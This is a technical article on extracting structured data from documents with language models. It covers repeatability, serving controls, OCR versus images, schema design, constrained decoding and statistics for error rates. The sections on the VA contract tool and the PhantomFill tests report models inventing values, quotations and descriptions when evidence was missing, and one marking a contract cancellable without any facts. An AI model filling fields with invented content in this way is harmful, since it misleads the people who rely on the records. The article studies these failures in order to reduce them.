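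Khatchadourian and Franco also suggest that the variation is inherent in very large models. The 1,000 identical texts from a 235-billion-parameter model are strong evidence against this. So is *Batch Invariance*, a document for the widely used serving program vLLM, which lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models that passed batch-invariance tests. A bank would learn more by testing its own model on its own server than by choosing a model for its size.

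### How to test repeatability

A repeatability test processes the same documents several times with the same prompt, schema and model version. The runs should cover busy and quiet periods, because runs on an idle server may all use the same batch size. Caching is also worth switching off, as Sarkar did, because a server that returns a saved answer will look perfectly repeatable.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports three tests of SGLang, another serving program. The first ran one prompt in batches of different sizes, the second mixed short and long prompts, and the third used prompts with a shared opening. In 50 trials of each test, the ordinary version produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic version gave the same output for a given prompt every time.

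The number of repeats depends on the purpose. Two runs on a large sample of documents are enough to estimate overall repeatability. Finding the individual fields that are unstable takes more. If a field alternates between two values and shows the less common one in a share *q* of runs, the chance that *r* runs reveal both values is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*r* − *q*^*r*

| Share of runs with the less common value | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
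|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.8%, as with Feynman's birthplace | 1.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% |

A sensible plan is to run several hundred documents twice, and then a few dozen difficult ones, such as faint scans and handwritten pages, ten times each. Both tests will miss rare changes. But if a field has the same value in both runs for all of 300 randomly chosen documents, the true rate at which it changes between runs is probably below 1%.

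The test should compare normalised values field by field, because a string comparison of the whole record would count every change in spacing, number format or field order as a failure. For a table of invoice lines, the program has to match the rows before it compares them, or one missing line will make all the later ones appear to change. If a field has a value in one run and is empty in the next, the test should count that as a disagreement.

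Khatchadourian and Franco's main measure counts any difference in the text, but they also report a factual measure that counts only changed citations and numbers. In one set of conditions at temperature 0.2, only 56% of Qwen's answers about the annual reports were identical, but the share with a factual change ranged from zero to 37.5%. The factual measure allows numbers to differ by 5%, which may suit a financial summary but is far too loose for extraction. Invoice totals of 1,250 and 1,300 would count as the same.

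Critical fields need their own repeatability figures, because an average across all fields can hide an unstable one. Suppose a record has 40 fields, of which 39 never change and the drug dose changes in 20% of repeats. Overall repeatability is still 99.5%.

### Controls and what serving software supports

Each control deals with a different source of variation, so an organisation may need several.

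| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant serving | Changes caused by other requests | Results may differ on another type of GPU |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Most flips caused by rounding | A few flips remain |
| Fixed retrieval order | Reordered passages in the prompt | Rounding and random sampling |
| Pinned versions | Unplanned changes of model, prompt or OCR software | The provider may withdraw the model |
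| Storing the first output | Conflicting values in later use | The stored value may be wrong |

Batch-invariant software always adds the numbers for a given request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. In vLLM it is still a beta feature that an administrator turns on with one setting. It runs on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. The long list of tested models includes only two vision-language models, the small Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B. An insurer that sends page images to a larger model would need to do its own testing.

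SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option, which also supports temperatures above zero by using a seed, a starting number that fixes the sequence of random draws. The same seed and prompt give the same output each time, while a different seed can give a different output.

These modes do not always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that models computed when batch size, prompt splitting and reuse of saved calculations changed. It tested two versions of each program's deterministic mode. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions gave matching scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, which is a good reason to heed the list. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the text, but it can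 when two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores.

The main drawback of batch invariance is slower generation. When Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short outputs from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, batch invariance raised the total from 26 to 42 seconds, even after the team had improved part of the code. The first release of SGLang's deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Xin and colleagues measured much bigger slowdowns on larger models spread over four GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long.

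The slowdown also depends on how many requests need determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single such request forced its whole batch onto the slower software and cut throughput by 56%. A bank could avoid slowing its other requests by using a separate server for the records that need determinism.

These slowdowns may soon shrink. Xin and colleagues' own system keeps the faster methods of calculation but stops the server from switching between them as the load changes. It took only 4% to 17% longer per token than the normal software. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape. Neither approach guarantees the same result on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this by restricting the arithmetic to operations that every GPU rounds the same way.

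Higher precision is a simpler remedy, but full 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. Their method used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

All of this requires control of the server, so a company that uses a model through a provider's website or programming interface usually has to rely on other controls. An easy one is to fix the order of the retrieved passages. Khatchadourian and Franco sort passages by search score, then break ties by the section of the report and the passage's position, so the same search always produces the same prompt.

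Pinning versions means recording and reusing the exact model, prompt, schema, OCR software and settings used to convert pages to images. With a hosted model, this works only while the provider keeps that version available. Within ten weeks, the hosting service had withdrawn four of the eight models Sarkar tested. An organisation that runs an open model can keep its own copy.

The simplest control is to process each document once, store the result, and have all later programs read the stored record. If someone runs the document again, the system should keep both results and flag any difference. This stops a claims department and an accounts department from holding different totals for the same invoice, even when the model's output varies between runs.

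### Whether audits need identical outputs

Khatchadourian and Franco argue that banks need reproducible outputs because a regulator may examine a decision months or years later. They quote guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as requiring "consistent and traceable decision-making". They take this to mean that a bank must be able to show that identical customer profiles lead to identical decisions.

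Auditors can trace an extracted value even if the model does not produce the same output again. To find where a loan amount came from, they need the source page, the recorded value, the model and prompt versions, and any later corrections. A complete log provides these even after the provider has withdrawn the model. Khatchadourian and Franco's own system keeps such a log, including the version of each source document and the passages the model received.

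Consistency is a stronger reason for deterministic serving. If two customers submit the same form and receive different decisions because one was processed at a busy time, a log can record the unfairness but not prevent it. Batch invariance would prevent it, but only when the inputs are identical. Two scans of one page differ in thousands of pixels, so a deterministic model may still read them differently. Deterministic serving also helps engineers, because when a changed prompt produces a different record, they can be sure that the prompt caused the change.

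Making outputs repeatable does not make them correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still compute the wrong output. Sarkar found that the models with the most repeatable lists were not necessarily the most accurate. If a model misreads 2.32 as 4.32, deterministic serving repeats the error on every run and removes the variation that might have exposed it.

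Fixed seeds make it possible to sample varied answers and still reproduce them. Suppose the model gives the smudged tax digit a 0.6 probability of being "4" and 0.4 of being "2". Five runs at temperature 1, each with a different seed, would have a 91% chance of not all agreeing, and a disagreement would flag the field for checking. An auditor who reused the same seeds on the same deterministic server would get the same five answers.

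For most extraction work, storing the first output and a full log provides an adequate audit trail at little cost. Deterministic serving is worth the extra cost when a regulator or contract requires an exact rerun, or when engineers need to test changes precisely. An organisation that can afford only one further improvement should spend the money on finding wrong values.

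## Preparing pages and designing the output form

An organisation can prevent many wrong values before the model writes anything by choosing whether the model reads embedded text, OCR output or page images, how much of each file it receives, and which answers the form allows. A form with no place for a missing value can lead even an otherwise accurate model to make up a value.

### Embedded text, OCR or page images

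An invoice that accounting software exports as a PDF usually contains its text as characters. A program can copy them exactly, so a tax of 2.32 can't turn into 4.32 at this stage. A copied table can still come out scrambled, because a PDF typically stores the position of each piece of text but not its row or column. Scans sometimes contain embedded text too, but it comes from the scanner's OCR software, which may have misread some characters.

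A company can give the model a scan's OCR text, its page image or both. When Shen and colleagues added OCR text to the image, Claude 3 Opus's F1 score rose from 50.1 to 71.5, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 76.8 to 75.6. The extra text mainly helps models that read images badly. Their examples show the usual mistake with each type of input. Given an image, a model read the part number "KL-840I" as "KL-8401". Given OCR text, a model returned a quantity of 12 from a neighbouring row instead of the correct 3.

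The quality of the OCR layout matters especially for tables. In *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, Schubert and Bießmann (2026) tested open models on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme. The models had to list each computer science or mathematics course with its subject area, name, grade and credits. The best OCR route and the best vision-language model tied at an F1 of 50.9%. MinerU, the OCR engine in the best OCR route, keeps each table row together and marks where cells begin and end. Most of the other engines put a line break after every block of text, which separates a course from its grade, and they did much worse.

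The OCR route also needed a language model with 235 billion parameters to match a vision-language model with 32 billion. Only 4 of the 35 combinations scored above 50%, partly because one wrong grade made the whole row count as wrong.

A sensible default for files that began as digital documents is to use the embedded text, plus the page image if they contain tables. For scans, a strong vision-language model can work from images alone, and Hsu and colleagues' results on memory tests suggest that images work better for handwriting. OCR is still worth running because software needs searchable text to find the right pages and check quotations.

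### Whole files or selected pages

A bank may need seven values from an 80-page annual report. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC tested whether to send the model the whole document. They used 120 scanned documents, about 3,000 pages, from the bank's customer checks.

Their system crops and straightens each page, improves the contrast and runs OCR. It then scores every page for each field by exact keyword matches and similarity of meaning, and sends only the highest-scoring pages to a small vision-language model. The table shows what percentage of fields their best combination of OCR engine and model got right, and what happened when they removed one step at a time.

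| Version | Financial statements | Payslips | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.0 | 96.9 | 87.3 |
| No image clean-up | 62.8 | 94.9 | 71.0 |
| No page selection | 51.9 | 96.4 | 63.3 |
| No detailed field instructions | 82.4 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| Whole PDF straight to the model | 43.9 | 88.7 | 55.4 |

Page selection made the biggest difference on financial statements, which typically run to more than 30 pages. It hardly mattered for payslips of one to three pages, where clear instructions helped most.

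Larger models handle whole files better. Ferguson and colleagues gave models complete credit agreements averaging 137 pages. GPT-5 extracted 86.9% of the fields correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash 85.4%. The test covered only ten agreements with 13 fields each, but it suggests that the 32-point gain at OCBC was partly due to the model's small size. Anthropic's service rejected all of these agreements because of its 100-page limit at the time.

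Selecting pages creates its own errors. If OCR garbles the word "revenue", or the company writes "sales" instead, the search may miss the right page and give the model other pages full of similar figures. The search may also select a table but leave out the note "in thousands" from two pages earlier. A team should measure how often the selected pages include the one with the answer. If they include it for only 95% of fields, even a perfect model can read at most 95% of the values from those pages.

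### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The crudest way to shorten a file is to keep only the beginning. In March 2025 the software engineer Sahil Lavingia did this in a tool for reviewing contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings that June.

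The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. It used one request to extract details such as the supplier and the total value, and another, with the same text, to determine whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica attributes the wrong values to outdated versions of the contract in some cases and to the model picking an irrelevant number from the page in others. Truncation may have made this worse where the right amount came later in the document, but the reporting does not establish that. Public databases already held the correct values. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them and that nobody cancelled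 a contract without human review.

Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model answered "not found" for every field, as its instructions allowed, but still marked the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The extraction step had worked properly, but nothing prevented the decision step from running without any facts.

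Truncation also changes what "not found" means. If a contract's total is on page 9 and the model receives only three other pages, "not found" is correct for those pages but wrong for the whole contract. The model can't detect this unless its input indicates that pages are missing. Software should therefore record which pages it sent and mark a field as "not read" if the search for its value was incomplete.

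### Forms with no place for a missing value

When a cut-off page leaves a field without evidence, the output form strongly affects what the model writes. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by changing the answer format while keeping the input and question the same. In one test, models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post. The input gave the number of likes and replies but no reply text, so every specific description was an invention. The table shows how often six of the 13 models invented a description.

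| Model | Free prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 reported that the evidence was missing whenever the format allowed it. Haiku's zero comes from refusing to fill in the form, which is honest but would stop an automated system.

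Usman also used customer-support tickets for untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required "customer sentiment" field in all 20 trials, but never invented a customer quotation. The quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write "no quote available", while the sentiment field allowed only a choice from a fixed list of moods. If a form required a number for an invoice total, a model could presumably invent one in the same way when the invoice was truncated.

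The inputs were artificial, and judging a mood involves more guesswork than copying an amount. The results still support giving every required field an explicit option to abstain. They also support testing whether the chosen model uses it, because all nine open models invented answers in at least 60% of trials even when the form included that option.

### Defining the fields

As Lonkar recommends, a form should distinguish between the reasons a value is missing. The table shows the states that an operation-date field might need.

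| State | What the discharge letter shows |
|---|---|
| Found | "Operated on 3 May 2026" |
| Absent | An operation, but no date |
| Illegible | A stamp across the date |
| Not applicable | A statement that the patient had no operation |
| Conflicting | Different dates on two pages |

A clerk can ask the surgeon for a missing date, rescan the page if the date is illegible, and ignore a date that does not apply. Shen and colleagues' prompt told models to skip any doubtful field and to return missing values as empty strings, which merged two of these cases.

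When the model finds a value, the record should hold the text as written, the normalised value, and a short quotation with its page number. For the German invoice, the quotation might be "Gesamtbetrag 1.250,00 EUR" (total amount) from page 1. Units should have their own field, because Han and colleagues found errors of scale where Indonesian reports gave amounts in *ribuan* (thousands) or *juta* (millions).

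The quotation should come before the value. A model writes in order, so it can use the quotation when it writes the value. If the value comes first, the model may choose a quotation to justify a guess. Putting the quotation first plausibly helps with copied values, but a team should test this on its own documents. Models can also invent quotations, as several did in Usman's tests, so software still has to check that the quoted words appear on the page.

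A field name alone rarely shows which value is right. The first definition below is quoted from the VA tool's prompt, which ProPublica reproduced in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The second is a corrected version written as an example.

| Version | Field definition |
|---|---|
| Bad | Total Contract Value (in USD) |
| Repaired | The most the government can pay under this contract, including all option years, after the latest amendment in the file. Do not use the amount for one year, the amount already paid, the price of a single item or the ceiling of a parent contract. Quote the amount and give its page. If no amount fits, answer "absent". If several fit, answer "conflicting" and list them. |

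Someone who knows contracts has to decide whether unused option years count toward the total. Otherwise, two careful people could enter different totals, with no way to tell which one the model should match. Even a clear definition can't correct for an outdated contract in the file.

OCBC's instructions for "dividend" similarly exclude dividends that the company has declared but not yet paid, dividends it received, and amounts per share. Removing such instructions lowered the overall score by about three points, as the table of OCBC's results shows, though the bank had tuned them for the model used in that test. With Gemma 3, accuracy on financial statements was slightly higher without them. Shen and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 76.8 to 78.9 by clarifying the schema and prompt.

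Format rules can also reject correct values. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked models for identifiers that began with a lower-case letter. For a building named after its address, a model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matched the name but began with a digit. Limits on text length caused many other failures. A field for the text as written should therefore have few format rules, and stricter ones can apply to the normalised value.

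Large forms need to be divided, since no model in Ferguson and colleagues' main test produced valid output for the 369-field schema. The length of the output also matters. The same study's schema for research papers had only 16 fields, but the reference lists brought the average record to about 25,000 tokens, and GPT-5 produced no valid record for any of the six papers. The divisions should follow the document's structure, for example with one request for the invoice header and another for each page of line items. Net, tax and gross amounts should stay in the same request, because the model can confuse them more easily when it extracts them one at a time. Dividing the form does mean sending some pages to the model more than once.

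### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema. Software first turns the schema into rules about which tokens may come next. In a date field, for instance, only a digit may follow the opening quotation mark. The software then rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to one.

Restricting a field to numbers can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose that, for the smudged tax amount, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to starting the word "illegible", 0.18 to "4" and 0.12 to "2". If the field accepts only numbers, the software rules out "illegible" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.30, which gives 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "2". At temperature zero the record contains 4.32, and nothing in it shows that "illegible" was the most probable answer before the restriction.

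Constrained decoding guarantees a valid format if the software supports the whole schema and the output doesn't hit a length limit. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. All five produced valid output on every task with constraints, while four of them had managed it on only 79% to 93% of tasks without. Accuracy also rose, because some models had written prices as text or with a dollar sign, and the constraint made them write usable numbers instead. But valid output can still have useless content, as when one model filled the body of an email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

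Records that fit the schema often contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate of 21 models fitted the schema 96.5% of the time but got only 80.4% of values right. *Lot Machine* (2026) found that constrained decoding made most models slightly more accurate on auction catalogues and one slightly less accurate. The compressed local models it tested could not produce valid JSON at all without constraints.

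Other tests found serious losses. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constraints lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn meeting requests into calendar entries, a task close to extraction. Every entry was valid with or without constrained decoding, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% when the format was only described in the prompt to 48% with constrained decoding. Nearly all the errors under constrained decoding were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray tested only one very small model, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy leading models would lose.

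Schema enforcement gave mixed results with large commercial models in early 2026. When Ferguson and colleagues turned on the providers' own enforcement, valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. All three providers rejected the schema for résumés, which alone eliminated 26 valid outputs out of 210 attempts. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from zero to 32.3% on research papers. Constraints seem to help most when a model would otherwise produce unusable output, and they can do harm when it already follows the format.

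Permitting abstention in the schema doesn't ensure that a model will abstain. Usman ran five open models under constrained decoding with "insufficient evidence" as a permitted answer. In about 200 trials, none of the models gave that answer for the sentiment of the replies.

A team should therefore run its own documents with and without constraints and compare the extracted values, since the share of valid outputs will nearly always be higher with constraints. If constraints reduce accuracy, Ray suggests letting the model answer freely and converting the answer to the required format afterwards. Ray's test only weakly supports this, because it reformatted the answers from the unconstrained run and so had to match their accuracy. Either way, only separate software can confirm that the net amount and the tax add up to the gross, because, as Verma points out, JSON Schema can't express checks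 that compare fields.

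## Measuring the error rate on a checked sample

An organisation can measure a model's error rate by comparing the model's output with reference records, which people fill in and check by hand for a sample of the organisation's own documents. The team decides which documents the error rate should cover, draws a sample, has two people fill in each record independently, settles their differences, sets the rules for comparing values, and only then scores the model. This order matters because a team that adjusts the definitions after seeing the score can easily justify changes that improve it.

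### Choosing the documents

The population is every document that the error rate should describe, such as all the invoices that the accounts department received in the past year. The sample is a random selection from a list of those documents. Examples that colleagues happen to have saved will probably include too many clean documents.

Lonkar points out that the error count should include documents that crash the software. If a system returns nothing for 5% of invoices and gets 99% of fields right on the others, its accuracy is about 94%. The sample should leave out any documents the team used to adjust its prompts. Lonkar also recommends reporting results separately for familiar and new suppliers, since a prompt may work well only on layouts the team saw while working on it.

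A small random sample may contain few difficult documents. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population by document type and scan quality, then drawing a set number from each group. Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, sampled 200 patients at a Zurich hospital, 50 from each of four grades of general health. Models read each patient's diagnosis list and calculated the Charlson index, a summary score of their illnesses. Without written guidelines, GPT-5 matched the experts' agreed score for 98% of patients in the healthiest group, 92% and 62% in the next two, and 46% in the sickest.

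The plain average is 74.5%, but it describes a hospital with equal numbers in each grade. For a hospital where the shares are 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, each group's result needs the matching weight:

0.40 × 98% + 0.40 × 92% + 0.15 × 62% + 0.05 × 46% = 87.6%

The weighted figure is the right one for that hospital as a whole, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 got more than half of the sickest patients wrong. The group results need to appear beside it.

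### Building the reference records

Two people fill in each record from the page without seeing each other's answers or the model's. If each gets 3% of fields wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on the same field only 0.09% of the time, so comparing the two records exposes nearly every mistake. The two annotators or a third person then return to the page to settle each difference. Where the page is ambiguous, Lonkar advises recording the ambiguity instead of choosing a value, so that a model gets credit for abstaining.

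An error rate of 3% is not pessimistic. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. People who searched medical records for values and copied them into research databases got 6.57% of fields wrong. Finding and interpreting a value is evidently much harder than typing it, since people who typed in data from a form got only 0.29% of fields wrong, or 0.14% when two people typed the same data.

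Double annotation doesn't catch a misunderstanding that both people share, and unclear instructions can also make them disagree often. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, two experts judged whether sentences from cancer research supported 51 statements that models had extracted. They agreed on 55% of the statements at first, and on 92% when they judged them again with written rules. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* reports that an audit corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels it checked, mostly because people had understood the definition differently. The instructions are worth testing on a few dozen other documents before anyone starts on the sample.

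The work is slow but manageable. Ferguson and colleagues needed eight hours to annotate each annual or quarterly company report, or about 160 values an hour. At that speed, 1,000 fields would take each annotator a little over six hours. Annotating their long credit agreements was slower, at about 90 values an hour.

Some teams save time by using a model to help build the reference set. In *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025), any value on which GPT-4o and one human annotator agreed entered the reference set automatically, and a physician settled only the conflicts. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4o and the annotator could both be wrong, and every such error counts as a correct answer when the team later scores GPT-4o. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists edited a model's draft, then annotated 196 of the cases again without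 it. Their agreement with each other hardly changed, which is reassuring, although it doesn't show how many errors in the draft they both missed. If money is short, having two people annotate only the critical fields is a safer way to save it.

### Human agreement and wrong reference records

The team should calculate how often the two annotators agreed before they settled their differences. Low agreement on a field usually means that its definition is unclear. The agreement rate is also a benchmark for the model's score. Pairs of experts in Borcard and colleagues' study gave the same Charlson score for 84% to 89% of patients, so the best model's 79% was closer to human performance than it looks. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a second annotator matched the first on 92% to 97% of fields, depending on the disease, but on only 76%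 to 86% of whole reports.

Overall agreement can look high when a finding is rare. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists agreed on whether a report contained an error for 97.9% of reports at one hospital. Most reports contained none, and a measure that leaves out the reports both radiologists had passed gave 79.4%. Many studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but kappa can look low when a finding is rare. The two experts who agreed on 92% of cancer statements had a kappa of only 0.29, because nearly all the statements were correct and chance would have produced about 89% agreement. Raw agreement reported alongside agreement on the rare cases is easier to interpret than kappa alone.

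Errors in the reference records usually make the model look less accurate than it is. If the model gets 1% of fields wrong, the reference has 2% wrong, and the errors are independent, the two will differ on about 3% of fields. Two-thirds of the model's apparent errors are then errors in the reference.

Existing databases are especially risky as references. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's output with a research database that hospital staff had filled in from the notes of prostate cancer patients. When an expert checked the database's values for the test patients, 7.5% needed correcting. The team also examined 24 cases from its development set in which the database had no date for a fitness assessment but the model returned one. The notes contained a date in 23 of these cases, and the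 model had found the right one in 14, but a simple comparison with the database would count all 24 as hallucinations.

Rechecking every disagreement between model and reference helps, but it misses errors they share. Borcard and colleagues reviewed the 51 patients on whom GPT-5 and the experts differed. GPT-5 was right about 17 and the experts about 22, while the diagnosis lists for the other 12 were too vague to tell. Counting those 17 as correct raises GPT-5's accuracy from 74.5% to 83%. But nobody rechecked the 149 patients on whom they agreed, and the reviewers knew which score came from the model. A fairer review would hide the source of each answer and include a random selection of agreements.

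Even careful references contain errors. *Beyond human gold standards* examined labels that two reviewers and an adjudicator had produced for 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials. For 88 of the labels, at least four language models disagreed with the human answer, and 38 of those labels turned out to be wrong, so the human reference was at most 96.3% accurate. In *VAREX* (2026), there were 91 test documents on which none of 18 models got a perfect score, largely because of remaining annotation errors. If 1% of the values in a reference are wrong, it can't be used to show that a model's error rate is 0.1%.

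### Fixing the matching rules

Scoring software needs a rule for deciding when two values are the same, and that rule can matter more than the model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a model that extracted details from company filings scored 55.0% when its answers had to match the reference exactly, and 98.1% when the software treated "Item 1" and "1" as equal. The researchers wrote that rule after seeing the problem, but they froze it before their final test. A team can do the same by working out its rules on trial documents and not changing them once scoring begins.

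Abbreviations cause similar trouble. *Bundesrecht* (2026) tested software that splits references to German statutes into their parts. Expanding abbreviations such as "S." raised the F1 score for sentence numbers from 91.5% to 99.6%.

Each field needs its own rule for what counts as a match. Ferguson and colleagues require an exact match for identifiers, allow amounts to differ by 0.1%, and use a language model to judge whether names mean the same thing, so that "ABC Corp" matches "ABC Corporation". Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) allow no numerical tolerance in LlamaIndex's test set, which is also named *ExtractBench*. Their rule is better for invoice totals, which have to be exact.

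A language model used as a judge also needs checking. He et al. compared their GPT-4o judge with human experts and revised its instructions until the two agreed on every fact in 95% of documents. Garza et al. note that different ways of counting errors can change a published error rate by a factor of two or more, so anyone who reports an error rate should also state how they counted errors.

### The main measures

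Suppose the sample has 1,000 fields. The documents contain a value for 800 of them and none for the other 200.

| | Right value | Wrong value | Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document has a value (800) | 760 | 16 | 24 |
| Document has no value (200) | – | 10 | 190 |

The model returned 786 values, and five measures describe how well it did:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Right values ÷ values returned | 760/786 = 96.7% |
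| Recall | Right values ÷ values in the documents | 760/800 = 95.0% |
| Field error rate | Fields wrong or wrongly empty ÷ all scored fields | 50/1,000 = 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | Values returned where none exists ÷ fields with no value | 10/200 = 5.0% |
| Whole-record accuracy | Records with every field right ÷ all records | Depends on how errors cluster |

*What level of automation is “good enough”?* also counts wrong values and wrong units as hallucinations. By that definition, this example would have 26 hallucinations, or 2.6% of all scored fields, instead of 10.

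Precision and recall help identify the cause of a low score. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues found that on documents of more than 50 pages, most failures lowered recall, because models stopped partway through long tables. The rows they returned were mostly correct. Splitting the document might fix that, but a better scanner would not.

Empty fields can inflate a score if they count as correct. In the statute test, each part of the reference was right in at least 99.7% of rows. But one part, a letter that few references include, had an F1 of only 79%, because the letter was absent in almost all the correct rows.

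If the 1,000 fields come from 50 records and the 50 errors fall in 20 of them, 60% of records are fully correct, although 95% of fields are. He et al. found a similar gap on financial pages. Llama 4 Maverick preserved 96.9% of the facts that experts had marked as critical, but in a separate review of a few dozen pages, 15.7% of the pages had at least one critical fact wrong.

### Rare conditions

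A model can be accurate for most patients and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 1% of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare condition, and a model reads every patient's file to flag those who have it. Its sensitivity, or recall, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 97%.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
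| Has the condition (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Does not have it (9,900) | 297 | 9,603 |

Only 90 of the 387 positive answers are correct, a precision of 23%. The overall accuracy is 96.9%, but a program that always answered "no" would score 99%. Raising precision to 90% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

Precision therefore depends heavily on the mix of patients in the sample. If the hospital tested the same model on 500 patients with the condition and 500 without, precision would be 97%. The hospital would have to recalculate that figure at the true prevalence of 1% before using it.

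Real searches for rare diseases show the same effect. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tested algorithms that look for possible patients in electronic health records. Most had a specificity above 99.995%, but the best precision was about 11%, for Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder.

Checking only the positive answers measures precision but doesn't find the patients the model missed. Measuring recall requires a set of true cases. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) calculates that 145 cases are needed to estimate a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points. At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need about 14,500 patients to include that many. A hospital might instead find extra cases through billing codes, but these could be unusually well documented, which would make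 recall look too high.

### How certain the result is

If a model gets 10 of 1,000 sampled fields wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate may be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, works poorly when errors are rare. In Anglin's simulations, some of its supposed 95% intervals on small samples contained the true value 60% of the time or less. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

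(*np* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

Here *n* is the number of fields, *p* is the observed error rate, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 10 errors in 1,000 fields, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In effect, the formula adds about four imaginary fields to the sample, two right and two wrong, which keeps the interval from being too narrow when the observed error rate is near zero.

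The true error rate can be above zero even when the checked sample contains no errors. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 fields would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1%. For any sample with no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of fields checked.

These calculations assume that each field is independent, which fields from the same document usually are not. The intra-document correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly errors cluster. It is 0 if fields from the same document are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. With *B* fields per document, the sample carries as much information as a smaller number of independent fields:

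*n* / (1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1))

The table shows three ways to check 1,000 fields when the correlation is 0.1.

| Documents | Fields checked in each | Equivalent independent fields |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 345 |
| 200 | 5 | 714 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 20 fields per document, an observed error rate of 1% has an interval of about 0.4% to 2.7%. Checking a few fields in many documents gives more information, though annotators spend more time opening files and finding their place.

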